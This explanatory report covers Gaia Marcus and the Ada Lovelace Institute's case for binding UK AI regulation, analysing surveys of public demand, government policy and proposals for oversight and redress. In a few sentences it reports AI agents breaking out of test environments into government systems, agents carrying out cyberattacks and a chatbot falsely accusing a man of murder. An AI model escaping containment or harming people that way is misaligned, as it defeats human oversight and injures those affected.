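# Gaia Marcus on public demand for AI regulation and accountability in the UK

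## Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute and UK AI policy since 2024

Gaia Marcus is the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent UK research institute on data and AI funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. She took over in 2024, a few weeks before Labour won a general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. The government has not introduced those rules, and much of what Marcus has said in public since then has been about their absence.

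Marcus argues that AI systems already affect daily life and public services, while the companies that build them are "largely marking their own homework", as she put it in the New Statesman's June 2025 interview *Gaia Marcus*. She says people in the UK want AI to be safe, supervised by a body independent of the companies, and open to challenge when it goes wrong. In her view, voluntary promises cannot provide this, because only law gives developers (who build AI systems) and deployers (such as the councils and hospitals that use them) a reason to comply. She told the interviewer that ministers who want to be "in the driving seat of AI" need "to know the brakes work". She thinks a growth-first policy, which puts AI adoption and investment ahead of new binding rules, risks losing the public trust that adoption needs.

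### Her career and the institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced on 2 April 2024 that Gaia Marcus would become its director in June. She followed Francine Bennett, who had served as interim director after Carly Kind left that February. Marcus still appears to hold the post, as two undated profile pages, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Gaia Marcus* and the IGC's *Gaia Marcus*, list her as director.

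Marcus came to AI through data policy. As head of the National Data Strategy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, she led the government's plan for getting social and economic benefits from data "while ensuring public trust in their use", in the words of the appointment notice. She was therefore working on both growth and trust as a civil servant well before she argued against ministers on the same grounds. She later held senior data posts at the Office for National Statistics and the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, where she worked on how local areas use data. She has a master's degree in human rights.

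Her comments on AI in the public sector reflect this background. When the New Statesman asked her for the biggest misconception about it, she named the idea that AI will "magically solve" old and complicated problems, and added that the underlying data often isn't good enough. She similarly told MPs in October 2025 that trying out an AI tool does not fix the ageing IT systems underneath it.

The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with eight partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, a trade body for technology companies. According to the institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025), it operates independently of government and the technology industry. Its staff do research, bring together people who disagree about AI, and try to influence policy. Much of the research uses surveys and structured discussions to find out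 what the public thinks and why. The figure Marcus quotes most readily, that 72% of people say laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, comes from this work and appears in the institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI*.

The institute campaigns for regulation as well as measuring public demand for it, so it is not a neutral pollster. In its strategy, it lists "specific changes in legal mechanisms" among the results it hopes for, and warns that a "quest for growth at all costs" can weaken the incentives to use AI safely. Its campaigning doesn't make its surveys wrong, but it is a good reason to read the questions as well as the percentages.

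### Existing regulators and five principles

The UK has no general AI law. The last Conservative government chose a "sector-led, risk-based approach" instead, as the law firm Taylor Wessing recalled in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), although rumours spread near the end of its term that it meant to legislate on the most advanced models after all. It had set out its approach in a white paper of March 2023. Regulators that already existed would each apply five principles within their own fields:

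- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Under this arrangement, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for how it treats customers and to the Information Commissioner's Office for how it handles their data. A company that sells diagnostic software answers to the medicines and medical devices regulator. Ministers argued that each regulator knows its own field, and that a single early law could burden companies and soon become outdated.

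The last principle, redress, covers how a person harmed by an AI system can find out what happened, challenge it and have it put right. Marcus asks for something similar. But the principles are guidance, and a regulator can act on them only with powers that Parliament has already given it for other purposes. Those powers are sometimes considerable, and Marcus has pointed to the UK's data protection law and the Equality Act 2010 as important protections.

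The arrangement is weakest on the models themselves, as opposed to their uses. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that UK law has "nothing framed specifically at frontier models", the most capable general-purpose systems. The AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, tests such models, but no law requires developers to give it access.

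### The promised AI bill, 2024 to May 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to fill that gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, when the monarch read out the new government's plans for legislation, the commitment was softer: the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this "somewhat more tentative". Marcus welcomed the commitment the same day, in a statement from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), but urged ministers to bring forward a bill "as soon as is practicable". Nine days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a consultation on the proposals would open shortly.

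In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford for building up the AI industry and spreading the use of AI. Ministers accepted nearly all of them. Their reply, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), mostly concerns growth. They agreed to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, to create "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning approval for data centres, and to open up public data through a National Data Library. They also agreed to help regulators develop AI expertise, and to ask the regulators most involved with AI to report publicly on how they had promoted AI innovation. In answer to one recommendation, ministers also kept the plan for an AI bill. The technology department would consult on legislation covering "critical risks" from the next generation of the most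 powerful models, and the government intended to give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. The target date was spring 2025.

Spring passed without a consultation. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year in favour of a more comprehensive one that would also cover copyright. The science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated that summer that the government remained committed to legislation. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025), Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted his statement alongside Kyle's identically worded assurance from a year earlier.

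Olney addressed her article to Liz Kendall, who had just replaced Kyle as technology secretary. In December 2025 Kendall ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". The following month Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote about skills, productivity and opportunity in his introduction to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin found AI "in the margins of other proposals", chiefly a Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, in sandboxes (real-world trials under controlled conditions) in areas where existing rules "currently slow innovation". It would also strengthen the duty on regulators to consider economic growth. Within two years, the government had dropped a promise to bind AI companies from its legislative programme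 and added a plan to loosen some rules for companies testing AI.

### Andy Burnham's government

Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer by September 2026, when he told the Labour conference that he would put AI "center stage" during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the same conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, Narayan said the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), because the country lacks the power and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a large language model there. Buyers thought the copyright point overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. Neither of Narayan's reasons would prevent a model built abroad from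 being used in the UK.

There are some signs that government policy is shifting. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If Parliament accepted the clause, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be a large change, but there is reason for caution, because Downing Street did not mention the power when it summarised the bill five weeks later.

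Parliament has pushed harder. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including no legal powers to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee, which has a Labour chair and members from three parties, argues much as Marcus does that the UK gains from AI only if its use spreads, and that this "will not happen if AI is not trusted".

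Burnham responded to the mood on 30 November, though not with a bill. He warned senior MPs that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He called for international agreement on four guardrails, to form a "Manchester Compact" under the G20 presidency:

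- people can control AI systems and step in when they go wrong
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good

Marcus could support most of that list. She and Burnham differ on the means, since Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirmed that the government wants an international agreement before dedicated domestic legislation.

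The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI and opposing a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, disagrees and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

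### The government's reasons

Ministers have given several reasons for all this, and the reasons have shifted over time.

Starmer's arguments for AI were mainly economic. In his foreword to the January 2025 response, he divided countries into those that will make and export AI breakthroughs and those "left to buy those breakthroughs". He wanted Britain, which he called the world's third largest AI market, in the first group. He also expected AI to cut NHS waiting lists and free frontline staff from paperwork. He opened his speech launching the plan with the case of a stroke patient whose blood clot an AI system had located, as the law firm Edwin Coe recounts in *The Law and AI*. He said in the same speech that the government would test and understand AI before regulating it, so that any rules would be proportionate and based on science.

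That position is sensible, because a rule written for one year's models may not fit the next year's. But it implies that the rules will come eventually, and it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's view, nearly two years later, that the testing itself should stay voluntary.

Reynolds argues instead that the leading models come mostly from American companies, which could withhold them from a country whose laws they disliked. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to US systems if the UK created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This is a real worry for a country that depends on foreign models, but it applies mainly to rules on developers. Marcus also wants legislation on how British police forces, employers and public bodies use AI, and it is hard to see why an American company would withdraw a model because the police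 had to follow rules on facial recognition.

In the January 2025 response, ministers wrote that the right regulatory regime "will drive AI trust and adoption", but they and Marcus disagree about whether such a regime needs new law.

### Her public statements

Most of Marcus's public record consists of statements, interviews and evidence, with little in the way of long signed articles. The main items are:

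- **2 April 2024, appointment notice:** she calls this a "critical moment" for shaping the effects of data and AI.
- **17 July 2024, statement on the King's Speech:** she says voluntary commitments from the industry "are not good enough".
- **5 December 2024, panel at the Élysée Palace, Paris:** if AI will transform society, as its promoters say, governments should govern it like other systems of that consequence.
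- **January 2025, comment on the Action Plan in ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs*:** she urges care over sharing health data, given past public backlash.
- **June 2025, New Statesman interview:** she says the use of AI often outpaces the ability to govern it.
- **September 2025, foreword to the institute's strategy:** she writes that "AI is people all the way down" and describes "deregulatory headwinds worldwide".
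- **October 2025, evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee:** people hold public services to a higher standard because they cannot opt out of them, as Marcus (2025) summarised it on the social network Bluesky.

All of these predate Burnham's government, so none of them can be used to answer Reynolds's point about access. Marcus's colleagues also speak for the institute, and their words can be mistaken for hers. On 12 June 2025, for instance, she posted a link to an article by Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the institute, on whether the UK needs an AI Act. The post included a summary that described the current rules as a "fragmented patchwork". Birtwistle also spoke to Breese in October 2026 about AI agents that had carried out cyberattacks, and argued that responsibility can rest only with the companies that develop and deploy them.

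## What the surveys show about public demand for regulation

Marcus uses the 72% figure as evidence that people in the UK want AI regulation, but this could mean that they would feel more comfortable with AI if there were rules, that they think rules are important, or that they would accept slower or more expensive AI in order to have them. Someone can find rules reassuring without being willing to accept those drawbacks, and ministers who worry that regulation would slow growth mainly need to know what drawbacks people would accept.

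The 72% comes from a question about comfort. Questions about importance usually produce higher figures, and the occasional questions about costs produce figures that vary much more.

### How the 2024 survey worked

*How do people feel about AI?* reports the results of a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The research organisation NatCen did the fieldwork from 25 October to 24 November 2024. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the survey used a probability-based panel, whose members are picked at random and invited to join. Many online polls instead use people who signed themselves up. This is a particular problem for surveys about technology, because people who rarely go online are unlikely to sign up.

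NatCen invited 5,650 panel members, and 3,513 UK residents took part, a response rate of 62%. Most answered online, but interviewers phoned 222 people who didn't use the internet or preferred to talk.

The researchers also recruited extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, and from Black and Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers so that the whole sample matched the UK population. This let them report on groups too small to study in most polls, but they recruited only 198 Black respondents against a target of 380, from a panel with just 353 Black members. In the survey, 57% of Black people were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. With so few Black respondents, the 57% could be out by about seven points either way.

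These problems are small by the standards of UK polling, and the sample is good, but interpreting the answers is harder.

### What would make people more comfortable

The comfort question let people choose as many of eight measures as they liked. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) list all eight in *BSA 42*, in a British Social Attitudes chapter that draws on the same survey. The most popular measure, at 72%, was laws and regulations that ban "certain uses" of technology and guide how people use AI in general. Clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision came next, at 65%, and 61% wanted specific information about how an AI system had made a decision about them. A little over half chose an assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable.

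The wording of the top option is very broad. It covers people who want to ban only one use of AI as well as people who want an AI Act covering everything. It also doesn't distinguish new laws from existing ones. Someone who doesn't know that data protection law already applies to AI might tick the box and be satisfied to learn that it does. Respondents could tick as many options as they liked, so nobody had to choose between laws and, say, better explanations.

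The question could also understate demand. Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous for any law to make them comfortable has no reason to tick the box, even if they badly want a law. So the 72% shows that most people would find rules reassuring, but it is a poor estimate of how many want Parliament to pass an AI bill.

### How important people think regulation is

The 2024 survey came closer to policy when it asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators, and not just private companies, to have four powers over AI:

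- stopping the use of a product that causes harm
- monitoring the risks from AI systems
- setting safety standards
- getting safety information from developers

Most respondents (88%) said the power to stop a harmful product was important. The institute says in the report's summary that over 75% thought it "very important" for government or regulators to have such powers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), described this result differently, reporting that 75% said government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, "should oversee AI safety". But the 75% were answering a question about the importance of certain powers, not about who should be in charge. The public was less decisive when the survey asked separately who should be most responsible for safety. Equal shares, 58%, chose an independent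 regulator and the companies developing AI. People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards companies and those over 55 towards regulators.

The report's own summary also blurs this result by saying that 58% believe "both" should be responsible. The two figures are separate shares that add up to 116%, so at least 16% of people must have chosen both, but the survey report doesn't establish that 58% did.

The institute then polled 1,928 UK adults about regulation alone. It published the results in early December 2025, a day after Kendall dismissed a general AI bill, as Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex. According to *Great (public) expectations*, by Imogen Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, 89% said it was important for AI to have independent regulation, and only 1% said it was "not at all" important. Majorities also supported mandatory safety testing (82%) and a power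 to halt the use of harmful tools (89%). The poll also found that 84% said they were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* also overstated a survey answer. It reported that 89% supported an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers", when 89% had said that independent regulation was important. This isn't far from the truth, because people supported those powers when asked about them separately. But people can easily call almost any protection important, and someone who says this about independent regulation may think that the Information Commissioner and the medicines regulator already provide it.

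### What people would give up

To find out whether people would give up something else they want in return for regulation, a survey has to present them with that trade-off. Parker describes some items that did this. In the best known, 89% agreed that nobody should release AI products until they are "proved to be safe", even if that takes longer.

People tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, partly because agreeing takes less effort than arguing. To try to avoid this problem, Daniel Stone, who runs the research group Diffusion, asked people to choose between opposing statements in *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026). YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for him between 27 November and 19 December 2025. Given one pair of statements, 85% preferred strong laws that force companies to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly.

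Stone's survey is not fully independent of the institute, as he thanks Marcus, Michael Birtwistle and Nuala Polo for their help with it. He also advises campaigners on how to win support for regulation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank with a different outlook, ran an earlier poll. Its *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) found UK adults almost evenly split between prioritising technological leadership and responsible development.

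| What people considered | What stood on the other side | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding products back until they are proved safe | Speed | 89% agreed | Parker |
| Restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds | Economic benefit | Almost three-quarters agreed | Parker |
| Keeping up with other countries on AI | Stricter rules | 38% agreed | Parker |
| Government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky systems | Innovation without bureaucratic delay | 78% chose the powers | Stone |
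| Requiring creators' permission and payment for AI training data | UK competitiveness | 70% chose the requirement | Stone |
| Responsible AI development | UK leadership in technology | 43% chose responsibility, 39% leadership | ITIF |

Most of these results favour regulation, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. It's hard to disagree with waiting until a product is "proved to be safe", since the alternative sounds like selling things that might be dangerous. Taken literally, "proved to be safe" is also a stricter test than regulators apply to medicines, which they approve when the benefits outweigh the known risks. Birtwistle has compared AI with food, aviation and medicines, and people who agreed with the statement may only have meant the kind of checks those industries face.

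The wording of ITIF's pair favours the other side. "Leadership" is attractive and "responsible development" is vague, so ministers can learn little from the near-even split about how people would view a particular law. The split does suggest that support for caution falls when the alternative is something people value, rather than trusting technology companies. Parker reports that 51% of people don't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, so some of the 85% who chose strong laws in Stone's pair may have been rejecting the companies more than choosing the laws.

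In the table, 38% agreed that it is important to keep up with other countries "even if this means lighter rules". This is the most useful number for judging the institute's case, because if people were agreeing with everything, most would have agreed with this too. Some of the other 62% will have been neutral or unsure rather than opposed.

Nobody asked respondents whether they would accept a specific drawback, such as a six-month wait for a new model or higher NHS costs, in return for mandatory testing. The institute's late 2025 poll came closest to Reynolds's worry about losing access to American models, with a statement that the government should prioritise UK AI companies even if that meant not using more powerful products from abroad. Parker reports that less than a quarter disagreed but doesn't give the share who agreed, so a large group could have been undecided. Stone's respondents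 also preferred less dependence on American technology, by 53 points, though his question didn't mention what they might have to do without.

### Whether demand has grown

Parker writes that "the public have never wanted regulation more". The main evidence is that the share of people who say laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. The 62% comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which surveyed over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022, just before ChatGPT became widely known.

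Unlike the earlier survey, the later one included Northern Ireland and recruited more people from particular groups. The researchers weighted both samples but still call the comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence" of change. Their caution is reasonable, but adding Northern Ireland can't explain much of the rise. People there made up 4% of the later sample, so even if all of them had ticked the laws option, they would have raised the overall figure by less than two points. The ten-point rise is also well beyond what chance would normally produce in samples of this size.

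A change in the questionnaire could matter more. In 2024 people answered questions about eight uses of AI, including mental health chatbots and large language models (text generators such as ChatGPT), before the questions about regulation. The 2022 survey included neither of these, though it covered a wider range of other uses. Thinking about mental health chatbots might well make someone more likely to favour laws a few minutes later. In slides about the project, the Ada Lovelace Institute lists "tracking" attitudes while staying timely as one of the challenges.

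Still, the rise fits with other answers. Concern went up for all six uses that appeared in both surveys, and concern about AI in welfare decisions went from 44% to 59%. Demand for rules probably did grow between 2022 and 2024.

There is much less evidence that public demand for regulation has kept growing. Stone treats the 62%, the 72%, the institute's 89% and his own 85% as a single rising trend. But the 62% and 72% come from questions about comfort, the 89% from a question about delaying products, and the 85% from a choice between laws and trusting companies. These figures can't be combined into a trend, and the last two would show a fall if they could. Stone's claim that differently designed surveys agree on the general direction is better supported. These surveys include the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, in which, as he notes, a majority wanted government rather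 than companies to be mainly responsible for safety.

The most recent of these survey responses date from December 2025, almost a year before Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point", so they cannot show how the public has reacted to the events of 2026.

### Support across political groups

In the United States, conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. Sippy and colleagues expected a similar pattern in the UK but mostly didn't find one. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 76% ticked the laws option, compared with 70% of the most right-wing third. The figure was 77% among people who put more weight on personal freedom (whom the researchers call libertarian) and 67% among those who put more weight on social order (authoritarian). Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, income, ethnicity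 and digital skills, but income and digital skills were more closely related to people's answers than politics was.

The chapter adds detail to the 72% figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because it uses the same data and three of its six authors work at the institute. Stone's separate data do support the point about breadth. He sorted people by their attitudes to AI, and even the group most excited about it preferred strong laws to trusting companies, by 69% to 24%.

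The agreement weakens when people consider particular uses. Sippy and colleagues scored each use from -3 to +3, where a positive score means that people saw more benefit than cause for concern. AI for deciding who qualifies for welfare scored 0.2 among right-wing respondents and -0.6 among left-wing ones. Police facial recognition scored 1.5 and 0.8 respectively. People on the left and right both like the idea of laws that prohibit "certain uses", but they would probably disagree about which ones. A bill could therefore become less popular once it names the uses it would restrict.

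Majorities elsewhere also seem cautious. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that citizens surveyed in six countries did not favour deregulation or unchecked AI innovation.

### Opinions about unfamiliar uses

Only 18% of people in the 2024 survey had heard of AI in welfare assessments, yet 59% said they were concerned about it. Most of those giving an opinion must have learned about the technology from the questionnaire, and their concern might change if they knew more. For most of the eight uses, people who had already heard of the technology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. This doesn't prove that information reassures people, since those who follow technology news may already like technology more. Graduates were less positive about most uses than non-graduates,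 so education in general doesn't seem to make people keener on AI.

Police facial recognition was the opposite case, as 90% had heard of it and 91% thought it was beneficial. The 91% figure suggests that the public is not simply against AI, and a police force could take it as permission to go ahead.

The institute says views depend on the use, and its data support this. It therefore asked about eight uses separately and let people report both benefits and concerns. People can want the police to have a tool and also want limits on it. In the same survey, 54% worried that facial recognition could lead to false accusations, and 56% worried about it gathering and sharing personal information.

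Answers also depend on the details of the question. In the 2024 survey, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing personal data with private companies to train AI. When Stone asked about the NHS sharing anonymised health data with trusted researchers and companies to develop new treatments, opponents outnumbered supporters by only seven points. Anonymity and the medical purpose probably explain much of the difference.

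### Priorities, trust and public deliberation

Even a sincere wish for regulation may not affect how people vote. Stone acknowledges that AI "does not register as a standalone priority" for voters, although he finds that supporters of stronger rules are more politically active than people who prefer lighter regulation. Ministers may reasonably conclude that delaying a bill would lose them few votes, despite the 72% figure.

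People also have little faith in the government that would write the rules. Stone found that 80% distrusted its ability to control AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, describes the same combination internationally, with general support for regulation but low or middling trust in both companies and governments. These views need not conflict. A policy researcher in one of Stone's focus groups pointed out that "the only entity that can make rules is government", so people have to demand that it become capable of making them. Distrust of ministers may also help explain why people like the idea of an independent regulator. On Stone's measure, the share of people who viewed independent regulators favourably was 26 percentage points higher than the share who viewed them unfavourably.

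Public deliberation can capture some of what these surveys miss. Participants hear evidence, question specialists and discuss a proposal before giving a view, usually over several sessions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of earlier evidence, argues that policymakers face complicated trade-offs and should consider people's experiences alongside expert advice. The institute's 2024 survey report recommends deliberative workshops on actual policy proposals where appropriate.

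A group discussing welfare AI, for example, could look at how often a system makes mistakes, how long an appeal takes, and what it would cost to have an official check every decision. Its members could then say which delays or costs they would accept, and why. But only a few people can take part, and by the end they know far more than the general public. Deliberation can therefore show what people would accept once they understand a proposal, but ministers would still need a survey to find out how many people hold that view now.

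## What she wants the law to provide: binding rules, independent oversight and redress

Marcus gave her clearest description of the law she wants in a short statement that the Ada Lovelace Institute released on 17 July 2024, the day of the King's Speech. It lists what legislation should cover but leaves open how most of it would work. Her later remarks supply some of the missing detail, and a parliamentary committee that wants much the same things added more in September 2026.

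### Binding rules

A company can drop a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, whereas a binding rule is a legal duty that somebody can enforce, with a penalty for ignoring it. A developer that voluntarily lets the AI Security Institute test a model is already doing what a law might require, but it can refuse next time, or release the model whatever the testers find. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

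Marcus said in the July 2024 statement that only "hard rules enshrined in law" can give developers and deployers a reason to comply and give regulators the power to act. Her claim about regulators is hard to dispute, but her claim about companies is too strong, since they also respond to lawsuits, bad publicity and customers. Six months later Marcus herself welcomed the government's plan to use its spending power to influence how companies develop AI. But spending power only influences companies that want public contracts, so it would not affect, for example, a recruitment tool that private employers use.

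She called rules for the most advanced foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on) urgent, but "only the first step". In her view, comprehensive legislation would also have to cover "sensitive or high-risk" uses, such as live facial recognition by the police and AI in the public sector and the workplace. A law on the most powerful models would leave out many of these uses, because police facial recognition is a specialised tool and an employer can flag staff for discipline with quite simple software.

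Marcus accepts that existing laws already apply to these uses. The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to have a lawful reason for using it. The Equality Act forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use software. Her colleague Michael Birtwistle was more critical in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), where he said the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He said very few rules apply to developing, selling or buying it outside safety fields such as medicine, and recruitment and benefits administration have no regulator of their own. The data protection and equality regulators can still act on a biased hiring tool, but usually after an employer has started using it.

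### Everyday harms and extreme risks

In January 2025 Marcus urged the government to "look beyond a narrow subset of extreme risks" and produce a credible plan to address "broader AI harms". Her comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan*. "Extreme risks" usually refers to dangers such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control. The broader harms include a wrongly refused benefit or a false match on a police camera.

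One objection is that extreme risks should come first because they could do the most damage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, which the UK's approach of governing AI where it is used had left out. The case for such a regulator has become stronger since Marcus spoke. According to the Commons business committee, AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026 and got into government systems. Government policy has moved in the same direction. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) is mostly about cyberattacks, loss of control and responding to serious incidents caused by autonomous systems.

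The two sides are closer than this suggests. Marcus wants rules for advanced models, and Ritchie and colleagues also want updated law on discrimination. They could still disagree about the order, because Parliament has limited time. If it can pass only one AI bill soon, there is a good case for starting with a short one on the most powerful models. But there is a serious risk that the second bill would never arrive, since the government has not produced the first in more than two years.

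The government has also responded to everyday harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) pointed to his ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Banning harms one at a time works reasonably well once everyone has noticed them, but people have to suffer each new harm before the government bans it.

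### Independent oversight

Marcus says that companies mark their own homework, meaning that the company that builds a system also judges whether it is safe. Independent oversight gives that judgement to a body that companies don't control and that ministers can't pressure to put growth first. The body also needs powers to test systems, stop their use and penalise companies. The AI Security Institute is separate from the companies, but it is part of the government and has none of these powers.

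Her statement asks for "new powers, resources and statutory underpinning" for regulators and the bodies that support them, including what was then the AI Safety Institute. Statutory underpinning means that Parliament sets out a body's job in law, so ministers can't quietly change it. Birtwistle told the human rights committee that the government had narrowed the institute's scope from safety to security and dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. A statute could prevent that kind of change. But Parliament can also create a statutory body that only gives advice, so statutory underpinning without powers would not meet her demand.

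Resources may be the hardest part. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, and that regulators warned MPs and peers in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not be enough. Narayan made a similar point in his October speech, saying that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors in 1833, and that even then it appointed only four for thousands of mills.

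Marcus also said in January 2025 that the government should be "cautious of formally requiring watchdogs to implement growth goals", because regulators exist mainly to protect the public and "could become discredited if they are not seen to be doing so". Suppose a regulator that has to report on how much AI innovation it has promoted investigates a hiring tool and clears it. People rejected by the tool would have a reason to doubt the result, even if the investigation was fair.

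This is plausible, but she gave no example of a regulator that had lost public confidence this way. Many UK regulators have had a duty to consider growth since 2017, which is much weaker than a duty to deliver it. Birtwistle offered a possible example in October 2025, when he noted that the Competition and Markets Authority had dropped an investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI after the government replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive. The authority gave a legal reason, that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. The episode shows how easily people can suspect that growth aims changed a regulator's decision, though it doesn't show that they changed this one.

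The government's October 2026 amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would meet only part of Marcus's demand. The inspection and testing powers would be binding because, as Smith notes, politicians could impose sanctions on companies that refused. But the powers would belong to ministers who are also trying to attract AI investment. Ministers and Parliament have a proper role in deciding how much risk the country should accept. Marcus's argument for independent oversight is stronger in individual cases, where a minister may not want to upset an investor.

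### Redress

Marcus asks for "new channels for transparency and redress". Transparency means people can find out that an organisation used AI and roughly how, and redress means they can do something about a mistake. People need both, since it is hard to challenge a system you don't know about.

Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster who gave evidence alongside Birtwistle, described a Norwegian man who knew what an AI system had produced about him but still got little help. The man had asked a chatbot about himself, and its reply combined his real name and home town with a false claim that he had murdered two of his children. When he complained, Fong said, the company "did not have much of a response", and he had to take legal action.

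Even with a right to sue, people may struggle to prove what an opaque system did. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* therefore recommends a "reverse burden of proof" in cases of algorithmic discrimination, which would require the organisation to show that its system had not discriminated. The Equality Act already shifts the burden once a claimant has produced enough facts to suggest discrimination, but claimants often can't get those facts.

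In her statement, Marcus calls for redress and also wants people "to have a say in when and how" AI affects their lives, which means consulting them before a council or employer adopts a system. This is the vaguest of her demands, and she doesn't explain what legal form it would take.

### Who pays when a public body's AI goes wrong

On 14 October 2025, Marcus told MPs why she thinks developers need duties of their own. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), she said that councils buying AI get too little information from sellers and know much less about the products than the companies do. Without overall regulation, she said, there is a risk that liability gets "pushed out to deployers", leaving the public sector "paying the price for a lack of regulation upstream", where companies build the systems before a council or hospital buys them.

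The main objection came on 7 July 2026, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers whose statements don't bind the courts, published its view of liability for AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with harms from the use of AI. It gave the example of an NHS trust whose AI diagnostic tool is defective. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, but it may be able to recover some of the damages from the developer under a 1978 law, according to another firm, Mills & Reeve.

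This weakens Marcus's point but doesn't defeat it. The patient can sue the trust without working out which company made the mistake. The trust then has to pursue the developer, which holds most of the evidence the trust needs to prove fault. A contract can also limit what the trust gets back. This all happens after someone has been hurt, whereas Marcus wants the developer to have a legal reason to find the fault earlier.

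### What the human rights committee recommended

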